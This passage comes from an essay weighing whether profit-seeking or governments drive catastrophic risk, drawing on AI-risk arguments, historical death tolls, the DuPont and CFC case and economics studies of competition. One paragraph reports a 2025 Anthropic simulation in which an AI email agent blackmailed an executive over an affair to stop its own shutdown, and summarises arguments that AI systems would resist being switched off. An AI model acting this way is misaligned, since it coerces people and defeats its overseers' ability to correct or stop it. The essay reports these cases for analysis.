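The textbook economist takes this problem more seriously. He once loved markets and still thinks they have made most people in developed countries richer than medieval kings. But he now believes that they are likely to lead to an uncontrollable superintelligence that probably kills everyone. Markets work well, he argues, because a baker who wants money has to make bread that people like, and doesn't need to care about them. The arrangement becomes less reliable as the baker's side effects spread:

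- If the bakery is noisy, the neighbours can bargain with the owner or move away.
- If it pollutes a whole city, there are too many victims to bargain, but the city's government can regulate it.
- If it pollutes the whole world, governments have to cooperate.
- If the harm comes much later, politicians have little reason to act before they leave office.
- If people also disagree about whether the pollution is harmful, and few politicians understand it, even a well-meaning government may not know what to do.

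He places AI at the bottom of this list. His argument doesn't favour government ownership, since he thinks politicians are often less patient than private owners. Someone selling a house may still repair the roof with buyers in mind, as Broome's forester does when planting. He suggests letting AI companies agree to slow down, although he worries that they might become too powerful.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen disagrees about the danger itself. In a June 2023 essay published by his firm, a16z, he called the idea that AI would decide to kill people a category error. He wrote that AI is "owned by people and controlled by people" and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He expected greed to spread AI's benefits, because a company makes the most money by selling to everyone on Earth. He accepted that criminals and terrorists would misuse AI, but thought existing laws and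 defensive uses of AI could deal with that misuse. a16z's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023) summarises his view as a preference for open markets over regulation.

The essay is stronger on who benefits from AI than on whether people can control it. In a simulation that Anthropic ran in 2025, described in the Australian Treasury lecture, a model working as a company's email agent found out that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Most other leading models also resorted to blackmail most of the time. The test was artificial and doesn't prove that the models wanted anything, but it shows that a system can act against the people in charge of it without being alive. Andreessen's comparison with a toaster therefore doesn't settle whether people can control AI.

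A reader who replied to Lovely's online summary of his Jacobin essay gave a better version of the optimistic argument. The reader wrote that today's language models mostly let people correct them, and that companies have no strong incentive to build a ruthless agent on purpose if it would predictably harm everyone, and more reason to build agents that are not ruthless. The reader accepted that a company might build a ruthless one by accident, but wanted an argument for this rather than an assumption.

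### If nobody can build it safely

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two AI safety researchers, argue that such an accident is what we should expect. Their reasoning is roughly as follows:

- Developers can reward a system's behaviour during training, but they can't choose the goals it ends up with, which will probably differ from what people want.
- Like the agents that worry Bengio and colleagues, the system will then have a reason to acquire power and avoid being switched off.
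- A system much more capable than humans would succeed. It would not need to hate anyone, just as the builder of a dam doesn't need to hate the ants in the valley he floods.
- Nobody would survive to correct the mistake and try again.

In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, written to accompany their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that no team using anything like modern methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. If so, a charity, a workers' cooperative or a government would fail in the same way as a company. Those who expect markets to restrain danger would also be wrong, because fear of losing customers can't make a company use a safe method that doesn't exist.

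The book's demands, as listed in a hostile review by the libertarian magazine Reason, do not depend on who owns the AI companies. Governments would stop all AI research and forbid anyone to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips without oversight. An international coalition would destroy illegal data centres, by bombing them if necessary, even at the risk of nuclear war.

The effect of changing the owners can be written as

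chance of catastrophe = (chance that someone builds it) × (chance of catastrophe if they do)

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is an 80% chance that someone builds superintelligence this century, and a 95% chance of catastrophe if they do. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 76%. If more careful owners reduced the 95% to 90%, the overall chance would fall only to 72%. Halving the chance that anyone builds superintelligence would reduce it to 38%.

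The result is different if the technology is less certain to kill everyone. The Australian Treasury lecture cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers who were asked in three different ways about the chance of human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. The median answers were 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Suppose the chance of catastrophe were 10% with a careless builder and 5% with a careful one. Replacing the careless builder would then reduce the risk by as much as halving the chance that anyone builds the system. So the builder's motive matters little only if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that care would make almost no difference. Most of the researchers in the survey appear to think the danger is much smaller than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

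Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, profit can affect whether anyone builds superintelligence, and when. If private investment has brought powerful AI closer, it has also left people less time to find a better method or agree to stop. They also think competition to sell products sooner and more cheaply encourages companies to cut corners, as they say it did at Volkswagen and Boeing. They doubt today's AI companies would be competent enough to succeed even if a safe method existed.

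Profit may also make companies less willing to ask for a halt. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a company which feels forced to continue because others are doing so should be begging world leaders to end the race. They criticise Dario Amodei, who puts the chance of a civilisation-level catastrophe at 10% to 25%, for comparing AI to cars and aeroplanes in testimony to Congress. A company that sells AI can accept safety tests and stay in business, but a halt could destroy most of its value. Its owners would therefore have a reason to prefer the tests even if they thought a halt would be safer. By September 2026, AI executives had called for a slower pace, but slowing down would still let their companies finish the work.

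A government that took over the companies would not have to satisfy their investors, which might make it easier to stop building superintelligence. But on Yudkowsky and Soares's account, the takeover would save nobody if the government kept building it for fear that another country would get there first.

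## Deaths and lasting harm from profit-seeking compared with war, tyranny and accident

People who blame profit for existential risk often point to tobacco or oil, while people who blame governments point to Stalin or the world wars. How the death tolls compare depends heavily on which deaths we count and whom we hold responsible.

The highest estimates of deaths attributed to business come from public health research. *Defining and conceptualising the commercial determinants of health* (Gilmore, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023), published in the medical journal The Lancet, attributes 19 million deaths a year, about a third of all deaths, to tobacco, alcohol, ultra-processed food and fossil fuels. Using higher estimates for some of these products raises the total to 33 million.

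The higher total is less reliable. It includes 11 million deaths from unhealthy diets of every kind, some of which resulted from eating too little fruit rather than too much of a commercial product. It also adds up separate estimates for each product, so a smoker who breathed polluted air and died of a heart attack may be counted twice. Neither total includes deaths from lead exposure. *Public health round-up* reports a similar 2024 estimate by the World Health Organization (WHO) of 2.7 million deaths a year in Europe and central Asia. According to *How commerce influences health and oral health*, this is 24.5% of all deaths in the region and includes work-related deaths.

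### How many people died

Tobacco has probably killed more people than any other product. The WHO estimates that it killed 100 million people in the twentieth century and now kills more than 7 million a year, while Gilmore and colleagues use an annual figure of 9 million. The WHO's annual figure includes about 1.6 million people who died from breathing someone else's smoke. The others chose to smoke, but often after the manufacturers had misled them. In 2006 the US federal judge Gladys Kessler found that the leading cigarette companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking.

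Leaded petrol did less visible harm. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, who worked for General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. By 1925 workers at three plants that handled it had died of lead poisoning. The Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, suspended sales that May while a committee set up by the US Surgeon General investigated, and resumed them in 1926. The journalist Jamie Lincoln Kitman argued in The Nation in 2000 that General Motors preferred lead to alcohol, which also prevented knocking, because it could patent the lead additive. If he is right, profit was a distinctive source of this harm. The United Nations Environment Programme estimated in 2021, when Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) calculated that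 childhood exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points.

Gilmore and colleagues cite more than 10 million deaths a year from fossil fuel air pollution. Lelieveld and colleagues (2023) estimate 5.1 million, and McDuffie and colleagues (2021) estimate about 1 million. Researchers disagree about how quickly the risk of death rises as air pollution increases and how much of that pollution comes from fossil fuels.

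Estimates for older harms also vary widely. *The Great Big Book of Horrible Things* (2011), by the American librarian Matthew White, ranks the hundred worst atrocities in history. The Second World War comes first, with 66 million deaths, and the Atlantic slave trade has 16 million. The SlaveVoyages database estimates that ships took about 12.5 million Africans on board and landed about 10.7 million, so roughly 1.8 million died at sea. White's larger figure must also cover deaths on land, which left far fewer records.

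The traditional estimate of deaths in the Bengal famine of 1769–70, when the East India Company controlled the province, is 10 million. It goes back to a claim by the Company's governor, Warren Hastings, that at least a third of the inhabitants had died. William Dalrymple, in *The Anarchy* (2019), gives 1.2 million. Nobody had taken a census of the Congo before King Leopold II of Belgium acquired it in 1885, so estimates of the deaths under his rule range from about one million to more than ten million. Estimates of deaths in the famine that Mao's Great Leap Forward caused in China range from 15 million to 55 million.

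The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated in *Death by Government* (1994) that governments killed 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, excluding soldiers killed in battle. He often took a middle value between the lowest and highest figures he could find, so an exaggerated source could raise his result. Tomislav Dulić (2004) found that unreliable sources had inflated Rummel's figures for Yugoslavia. Rummel attributed 62 million deaths to the Soviet Union over seventy years. The historian Timothy Snyder, who could use research from the Soviet archives, put civilian deaths under Stalin at about 9 million, including foreseeable deaths from hunger and in the camps. White's figure for Stalin is 20 million.

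| Harm | Deaths | Range or qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Killing by governments, 1900–1987 | 169 million (Rummel) | Probably too high, and overlaps with the wars below |
| Tobacco, twentieth century | 100 million (WHO) | Another 7 to 9 million a year now |
| Second World War | 66 million (White) | About 50 to 85 million |
| Great Leap Forward famine | About 30 million | 15 to 55 million |
| Atlantic slave trade | 16 million (White) | About 1.8 million at sea alone |
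| First World War | 15 million (White) | About 15 to 22 million |
| Congo Free State | 10 million (White) | About 1 million to more than 10 million |
| Bengal famine, 1769–70 | 10 million (traditional) | 1.2 million (Dalrymple) |
| Air pollution from fossil fuels | About 5 million a year | 1 to 10 million a year |
| Leaded petrol | About 1.2 million a year | Deaths that ending its use now prevents |

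### Who was in charge and what they wanted

Rummel later raised his total for the whole century from 174 million to 262 million. He added 38 million for the Great Leap Forward, because he had decided that Mao knowingly let people starve, and about 50 million for colonial rule after reading about the Congo. He was legally right to blame a government for the Congo, because Leopold was the absolute ruler of a recognised state. But Leopold ran it to profit from ivory and rubber, and his agents held women hostage until their husbands brought in enough rubber.

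The table below therefore classifies each harm twice, by who had legal control and by what the people making the decisions mainly wanted.

| Harm | Legal control | Main aim | Does it change sides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World wars | States | Territory, security, ideology | No |
| Great Leap Forward famine | State | Rapid industrialisation, power | No |
| Atlantic slave trade | Merchants and chartered companies | Profit | No |
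| Bengal famine | A company that also governed | Profit | Yes, if the Company counts as a government |
| Congo Free State | State | Profit | Yes |
| Tobacco | Companies and state monopolies | Profit, tax revenue | In part |
| Leaded petrol | Mostly companies | Profit | Mostly no |
| Fossil fuels | Mostly state-owned companies today | Profit, state revenue, energy supply | In large part |

The East India Company is hard to classify because its shareholders expected dividends, but from 1765 it also collected Bengal's taxes. It kept collecting them through the famine, and Hastings reported that revenue was higher in 1771 than in 1768, despite all the deaths. The tobacco industry is also hard to classify because China's state monopoly makes more than 40% of the world's cigarettes. Gilmore and colleagues count state-owned enterprises as commercial.

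White's figures for the two world wars, the rule of Mao and Stalin, and the Congo add up to 151 million deaths under governments. The slave trade and the traditional figure for Bengal add up to 26 million under companies. Classifying the deaths by aim instead moves the Congo to the profit category, so the totals become 141 million for other motives and 36 million for profit. Under either classification, governments pursuing power or ideology account for far more deaths.

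But adding the twentieth century's tobacco deaths brings the profit side to 136 million, almost level with the other side. Adding two years of air pollution deaths at Lelieveld and colleagues' rate would then put profit ahead, if state-owned oil and coal companies count as profit-seekers. So which side is larger depends more on whether we include slow deaths from products than on how we classify the Congo. The uncertainty in the Great Leap Forward's death toll alone is 40 million, several times the gap between the two sides.

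Even classifying deaths by aim is crude. The German chemical company IG Farben used forced labour from Auschwitz for profit, but those deaths are counted as part of the Second World War. Slave traders wanted money, but they relied on governments to charter companies, defend forts and enforce the ownership of people.

### What happened when someone else took over

Death tolls don't show what a different owner would have done in the same place, but occasionally the owner did change. Belgium took over the Congo from Leopold in 1908, after an international campaign against him. Although forced labour continued, the worst of the terror used to make people collect rubber ended. This is some evidence that profit-seeking had made the harm worse. But Belgium also had a parliament that could question its officials, whereas Leopold had answered to nobody in the Congo, so the improvement fits Kemp's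 argument about unchecked power equally well.

Famines continued in India after 1858, when the British Crown took over from the shareholder-owned East India Company. The famine of 1876–78 killed more than five million people while officials kept relief meagre, partly to save money.

The English slave trade shows that competition can increase the harm done by profit-seeking. The Royal African Company, which had a legal monopoly until 1698, did terrible harm in pursuit of profit. When Parliament opened the trade to other merchants, they shipped many more enslaved people than the Company had.

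### Fossil fuels

Exxon's scientists warned its executives from at least 1977 that burning fossil fuels could warm the planet dangerously. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested how accurate those warnings were. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers and found 16 temperature projections. Twelve came from models that the company's scientists had built or run, usually with outside researchers.

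Supran and colleagues compared the projections with later temperatures in two ways. One was to compare the warming per decade. But a good climate model can predict the wrong temperature if its users guess wrongly how much carbon dioxide people will emit. So the other test compared how strongly temperature responded to the extra heat that the emissions trapped:

warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide = 3.7 × (change in temperature) / (change in trapped heat)

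A doubling of carbon dioxide would trap an extra 3.7 watts of heat per square metre, so if 1.85 extra watts brought 1°C of warming, a doubling would bring about 2°C. A projection passed if it differed from what happened by no more than the margin of error.

Between 63% and 83% of the projections passed, depending on the test. The average projected warming was 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, about the same as in projections by academic and government scientists. Exxon's scientists also correctly predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable in about 2000.

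According to Supran and colleagues, the company publicly exaggerated the uncertainties, disparaged climate models and claimed not to know whether people were causing the warming. The paper discloses that Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell their shares in those companies. ExxonMobil denies misleading people. But other researchers can check the accuracy of the projections by repeating the comparison, whatever their opinion of the company. Exxon's managers had good information about a global danger, so better knowledge is not always enough to make a company careful.

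Most fossil fuels now come from state-owned companies. InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update* attributes about 54% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement in 2024 to state-owned producers and 23.7% to investor-owned ones. The ten largest emitters were all wholly or mostly state-owned, led by Saudi Aramco and Coal India. Most state-owned companies increased their emissions that year, while most investor-owned companies reduced theirs.

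The pattern goes back decades. Since the start of the Industrial Revolution, investor-owned companies in the database have produced 24.1% of emissions and state-owned companies 31.0%. Another 14.8% came from what InfluenceMap calls nation-state producers, a category used mainly for coal that treats a country's whole output as one producer's. When these are counted with state-owned companies, state-controlled production has accounted for more emissions than investor-owned companies in every decade since the 1950s. The ranking of the three categories taken separately is less stable. Carbon Majors reports that its 2023 update reassigned coal from several countries to individual companies, the largest of them state-owned. This helped to make state-owned companies the largest category, although the same governments had already controlled much of the coal.

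The figures weaken the claim that private ownership is a distinctive source of climate change. If governments had owned Exxon and Chevron, they would probably have pumped the oil too. But state ownership does not remove the profit incentive. Saudi Aramco sells oil in the same market as Exxon, and its owner wants the money. The large state share partly reflects where the oil and coal are, so it doesn't prove that governments are more reckless. Some governments also resist limits on production. At the United Nations climate conference in November 2025, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and India were among those that opposed a plan to move away from fossil fuels, and the plan failed.

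### The gases that damaged the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came from the same company as leaded petrol and largely from the same chemist, Midgley. They were cheap and, unlike some earlier refrigerants, not poisonous. By the mid-1970s the American chemical company DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997).

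In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and break down there, releasing chlorine. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen. Because the reaction doesn't use up the chlorine, a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more of the sun's ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it can cause skin cancer and damage crops.

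DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, but it asked for a delay of two or three years and warned that the industry supported more than 200,000 American jobs. Customers acted before regulators did. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and other consumer brands followed. American regulators banned most such uses in 1978. This is a good example of buyers restraining a danger that mostly threatened other people, but they could easily buy a different spray can. By the mid-1980s, growing use in refrigerators, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the reduction.

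DuPont had found possible substitutes by 1980, but they cost more, and few customers would pay extra while CFCs were legal. Smith (1998) reports that the company cut its spending on developing substitutes from $3–4 million a year to nothing in the early 1980s. It also helped set up an industry group that opposed further limits. New studies suggested that the damage to the ozone layer would be smaller than scientists had feared, so DuPont had a scientific argument as well as a commercial one.

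In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1986 DuPont's scientists concluded that continued growth in CFCs would do serious damage, and that September the company announced that it supported an international limit on emissions. It said it had thought there was time to wait for better science, but production was growing again and nobody could say what rate of growth was safe. It also said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if someone provided "the necessary incentives".

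DuPont stood to gain from a limit on CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the substitutes were likely to sell for five to ten times the price of the two main CFCs, which by then made little money. The substitutes were also harder to make, so DuPont would face fewer competitors. But customers would buy them only if governments restricted CFCs. An international agreement would also prevent European companies from gaining an advantage over an American firm that had to stop making CFCs.

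DuPont said it decided to stop making CFCs because of the scientific evidence. In February 1988, after most major producing countries had agreed to halve production, it still told American senators that the evidence didn't justify dramatic cuts. In March a scientific panel found that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. One of its managers later testified that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. Maxwell and Briscoe think nobody needed to, because the company had begun moving to substitutes in 1986.

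The timing fits either motive, since the science and the commercial outlook changed together. DuPont's research budget is better evidence of a profit motive. According to Smith, the company raised its spending on substitutes to its usual research level only in 1988, after the treaty had guaranteed a market for them. DuPont was still making some CFCs in 1995, and said that governments and customers had asked it to.

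INSEAD (2026), in a teaching case for business students, asks why DuPont didn't act in the early 1970s. One reason is that no company could earn much by replacing CFCs until governments agreed to restrict them. Profit-seeking delayed the ban until substitutes became better business than CFCs, and then helped it along. Giving up CFCs was also fairly cheap for DuPont, since they made up only about 2% of its sales, whereas an oil company asked to give up oil would lose most of its business. Maxwell and Briscoe made a similar point in 1997, warning that climate change would be harder to prevent because a few industries would bear much of the cost while the benefits would be spread thinly.

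The ban probably prevented a global disaster. NASA's *The World We Avoided by Protecting the Ozone Layer* describes a simulation of a world without it, in which nearly two-thirds of the ozone is gone by 2065 and the sun in Washington can burn skin in five minutes. According to UCAR's *Protecting the ozone layer is delivering vast health benefits*, the treaty and its later amendments will prevent about 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer in the United States alone. The ozone layer should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic and by 2040 over most of the world, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Those dates come from a 2022 scientific assessment, and NOAA lists the next one as due on 31 December 2026.

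Luck also played a part. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that industry might have used bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently, instead of chlorine. He said there could then have been an ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, before anyone knew what was causing it.

### Why a larger death toll need not mean a larger risk of extinction

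There have been far more companies than governments, so companies could cause more disasters in total even if each one were safer. Suppose companies ran 1,000 dangerous projects and 50 ended in disaster, while governments ran 20 and 5 ended in disaster. Companies would have caused ten times as many disasters, but a government project would have been five times as likely to cause one. To compare motives, we would need to know how many dangerous projects companies and governments each ran without killing anyone, and nobody has counted them.

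Comparisons of death tolls also depend on the size of the world's population at the time. White attributes about 40 million deaths each to Mao and Genghis Khan, but Genghis Khan's victims were perhaps 10% of everyone then alive, while Mao's were little more than 1%.

The most important difficulty with comparing death tolls is that the harms that kill the most people in ordinary times may have almost no chance of killing everyone. Tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year, but about 130 million are born, and humanity would survive even if everybody smoked. CFCs have killed far fewer people, but they threatened the whole planet. An engineered virus may also pose such a threat before it has been released or killed anyone.

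A simple formula shows how little the common disasters reveal about the worst ones. Suppose that, of all disasters that kill at least 10 million people, the share that kill at least x is

(10 million / x)^α

where a lower α means that very large disasters are less rare. To kill all eight billion people alive, a disaster would have to be 800 times as large as the smallest in the group.

| α | Share of these disasters that would kill everyone |
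|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 28 |
| 1 | 1 in 800 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 22,600 |

Suppose companies cause twenty such disasters a century with an α of 1.5, and governments cause two with an α of 0.5. The expected number of disasters that kill everyone is then about 80 times as high for governments as for companies. Swapping the two values of α would make it thousands of times as high for companies as for governments. History contains only a few dozen disasters of this size, too few to estimate α well for either group. The formula might also fail long before extinction, because the last survivors on remote islands could be much harder to kill than the first billion people.

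We also can't have records of an extinction. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) worked out how this could mislead people who judge a danger by the past. Let P be the chance that some catastrophe happened, and Q the chance that humanity would survive it. Among the possible histories that leave anybody alive, the share that include the catastrophe is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this comes to 1 in 11. Survivors who relied on their own history would think the catastrophe had been unlikely, although it had an even chance of happening. The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes that this effect should change our estimates of future risk. But even if he is right, we can't tell from a history without extinctions whether companies or governments are more likely to cause one.

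The death tolls also leave out benefits. Fossil fuels have heated homes and helped to produce fertiliser, and companies developed fluoride toothpaste. Governments have saved lives on the same scale as they have taken them. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century before a WHO campaign, with American and Soviet support, eradicated it. A fair comparison would subtract the lives that companies and governments each saved, but it would also have to estimate how many of those people someone else would have saved anyway.

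The owners of dangerous technology have also changed. In the twentieth century, governments held the nuclear and biological weapons, so only they had much chance of causing a sudden global disaster. Companies caused deaths mostly by selling products that killed people slowly, one at a time. Companies now own the most capable AI systems, and the death toll from cigarettes is a poor guide to how they will treat a technology that could kill everyone at once.

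## Whether profit and competition make firms less careful

Economists have studied whether profit makes companies careless by comparing firms that came under stronger commercial pressure with similar firms that did not. These comparisons are closer to an experiment than death tolls are. Nearly all of them compare one profit-seeking firm with another, so they are good evidence about the effects of a stronger profit incentive or a new rival, but weaker evidence about whether profit is a distinctive source of risk.

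### Nuclear plants sold to market-driven owners

Starting in the late 1990s, about half of America's nuclear reactors passed from regulated utilities to companies that sold electricity at market prices. The utilities were local monopolies, and state regulators set prices that let them recover their costs and earn a fair return. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make money.

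Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared how safety changed at the reactors that changed hands with how it changed over the same years at the others. The comparison removes the effect of anything that happened to every reactor, such as a new federal rule. An earlier version in her dissertation, *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), covers 103 reactors and gives these estimates:

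| Measure | Change after the sale | Change for a given output |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunctions that cause an unplanned shutdown or change in power | −17% | −28% |
| Fires | −46% | −54% |
| Serious enforcement actions by the federal safety regulator | −35% | −42% |

The right-hand column adjusts for reactors running more of the time after a sale, which gave more chances for something to go wrong. The estimates in the middle column are imprecise because accidents at nuclear plants are rare, but they make it unlikely that malfunctions or enforcement actions rose by more than about 6%. Workers' exposure to radiation also seems to have fallen.

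Hausman's explanation is that a shutdown costs a market-driven owner a lot of money. She cites running costs of 2.17 cents per kilowatt-hour for nuclear plants and 4.05 cents for fossil-fuel plants. If electricity sold for 4.05 cents, an average reactor producing seven million megawatt-hours a year would lose about $360,000 in operating profit each day it was idle. A regulated utility could often pass the cost of replacement power on to customers, so it had less to lose.

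The plants' old and new owners both wanted profit, so the sales mainly changed who paid for a shutdown. The sales also brought in specialist companies. Entergy, one of the larger owners, flew an expert and his equipment from one reactor to another on the company jet to repair a generator. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better management rather than stronger incentives.

The result is also disputed. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on malfunctions. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply the same year. The cautious reading is that safety did not get noticeably worse and may have improved.

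The risk of a meltdown matters most for existential risk, but nobody could measure it. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman assumes that this risk rises and falls with the smaller problems she counted. She also warns that owners pay too little of the cost of a disaster to take adequate care on their own. As of 2010, each plant needed $375 million of private insurance. If a disaster cost more than that, all the operators would contribute about $112 million per reactor, bringing the total to roughly $12 billion, and the federal government would pay the rest. The limit on the owner's share has the same effect as limited liability in the example of the trillion-dollar firm.

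Hausman thinks her result depends on a regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. She also thinks it might not hold for a plant about to close, since its owner has few future profits to protect.

### Vehicle tests and the arrival of a rival

In New York State, private garages test whether cars pollute too much. Because the state fixes the price of the test, garages can't compete by charging less, but they can attract drivers by passing cars that should fail. A driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to return the next year, and a regular customer may spend thousands of dollars a year on repairs.

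*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. Each extra rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjustment for the neighbourhood and the car's age, model and mileage. Only 7% of cars failed, so an increase of 0.07 points means that one more of every hundred cars that should have failed passed.

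Stations might cluster in places where people look after their cars better. Bennett and colleagues checked this in several ways:

- Some stations tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a city's police cars, and had no customers to lose. They did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours.
- A mechanic could cheat by erasing a car's stored fault codes, which was easier with cars built before 2001 because the rules were looser. Each rival raised the pass rate of those cars by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on newer ones.
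- New stations, which most needed customers, responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones.

The main weakness is that Bennett and colleagues infer the mechanics' cheating from pass rates and did not observe it directly. Still, it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for the difference between cars built in 2000 and 2001.

In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) explain why competition could matter more than the small New York effect suggests. In Chile the government decides how many companies may test vehicles in each area, and about half of the areas have only one. Barahona and colleagues used more than 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old to compare results for the same vehicles and companies before and after a rival entered.

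A new rival raised the overall pass rate at existing vehicle inspection companies by nearly ten percentage points. The pass rate for the pollution test alone rose by about five points from 90%, so companies rejected half as many polluting vehicles. The effect was strongest where the rival ended a monopoly. Companies became more lenient at least six months before the rival opened, perhaps to win a reputation for easy passes.

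When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which already had several companies, they found almost no effect, apparently because most of the damage had happened when the first rival arrived. In New York, too, the first rival had about three times the effect of the average one.

Air pollution rose by about 20% where a new company entered. This figure calls for more caution than the pass rates, because the government added companies mainly where the number of vehicles was growing, and more vehicles would cause more pollution anyway. Barahona and colleagues calculate that, compared with having a single testing company, competition has made vehicle emissions in Santiago 31% higher, while abolishing the tests would make them 56% higher. Competition has therefore eliminated more than half of the programme's benefit there.

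The Chilean monopolies were private companies that also wanted profit, but disappointed drivers could not go to a rival. In this case competitive pressure did more harm than the profit incentive alone. An older study of California by Thomas Hubbard, cited by Barahona and colleagues, compares private inspectors with state officials who had no profit to make. The officials rejected cars more than twice as often. If both groups tested similar cars, this is some evidence that profit-seeking and competition together made inspectors less careful than a government would have been. The comparison can't separate their effects, because the state officials had no competitors either.

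### Nursing homes bought by private equity

Private equity firms raise money from investors, buy companies partly with borrowed money, and usually aim to sell them at a profit within several years. This gives them a stronger reason than most owners to increase profits quickly.

In the working paper *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2021, revised 2023), Gupta, Howell and colleagues studied about 12,400 for-profit nursing homes in the United States, 1,674 of which private equity firms bought between 2000 and 2017. The study included 4.2 million short-stay patients, often recovering from a hospital procedure, who were covered by Medicare, a public insurance programme.

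A simple before-and-after comparison with other nursing homes suggests that a private equity buyout raised deaths during the stay and the next 90 days by about 2%. But the homes also took in healthier patients after a buyout, which would hide some of the harm. Gupta and colleagues therefore used the distance from each patient's address to the homes. People tend to choose a nursing home near where they live, and living near one owned by a private equity firm should not make anyone sicker. If patients who live near such homes die more often than similar patients who live near other homes, the ownership is probably responsible.

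This method gave a much larger effect. Going to a nursing home owned by private equity raised the chance of death by about two percentage points, or 11%. Gupta and colleagues calculate that this amounts to about 22,500 extra deaths over twelve years.

They also looked for causes and found that nursing assistants spent 3% less time with each patient. Assistants help patients move around and keep them clean, which prevents falls and infections. The homes hired more registered nurses, whose work is more medical. Deaths rose proportionally more among healthier patients than among very sick ones. The homes' interest payments more than tripled, and care got worse mainly in homes with more debt.

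The 11% figure comes from patients who chose a home because it was near, and they may have been less able than others to judge its quality. Gupta and colleagues used another statistical model to estimate the effect on the average patient in their sample and got a similar figure, though some patients seem to have benefited slightly. Private equity firms also did not buy homes at random, so the result may not apply to the homes they did not buy.

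Gupta and colleagues report that a study of five nursing home chains in Ohio found little sign of worse care, but it did not measure deaths. CBS News quoted a private equity trade group as saying that Gupta and colleagues' findings conflicted with research showing good care, especially during the COVID-19 pandemic. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge two studies in which homes owned by private equity did as well as others or better during the pandemic, which their own data do not cover.

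Another study, by Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, found that private equity improved nurse staffing in nursing homes that faced more competition and reduced it in those that faced less. Competition thus seems to have made nursing homes more careful, although it made vehicle testers less careful. The difference may be due to what customers want, since patients' families look for good care while drivers look for a lenient test.

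### Experiments on competition and moral behaviour

In the laboratory, researchers can change the amount of competition while keeping everything else the same. In an early experiment, more people gave up money to save a mouse's life when they decided alone than when they traded in a market. Later experiments produced conflicting results, partly because researchers measured competition and morality in different ways.

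Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked research teams around the world to design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behavior. They received 95 designs, chose 50 at random, and ran the 45 that the teams completed. In each experiment, some participants competed and others did not. The 18,123 participants could win or lose real money.

On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.086 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people in the same group usually differ from one another). If behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who had competed would have behaved better than a randomly chosen person who had not about 48 times in 100, compared with 50 if competition had no effect.

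The results differed between designs by much more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. Huber and colleagues found some evidence of harm in the half of the designs that other researchers had rated lower in quality, but not in the half they rated higher.

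The participants were strangers playing online for small amounts of money, and nobody could fire them for losing. The experiments give little support to the idea that competition corrupts people's character. But a manager with ordinary morals can still approve something dangerous because his company would otherwise lose a large order.

### How Volkswagen chose to cheat

Around 2006 Volkswagen wanted to sell many more diesel cars in the United States. When it pleaded guilty to American criminal charges in 2017, the company admitted that its engineers had realised they could not design an engine that would both meet the new pollution limits and attract enough customers. Their supervisors told them to write software that would turn the pollution controls fully on when it recognised an official test and weaken them on the road. Some employees objected, but a manager decided to go ahead and told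 those present not to get caught.

Years later some of the cars began to break down. The engineers suspected that the software was leaving the controls fully on too often, which put extra strain on the exhaust system. They kept the software and reprogrammed it to recognise normal driving from the movement of the steering wheel.

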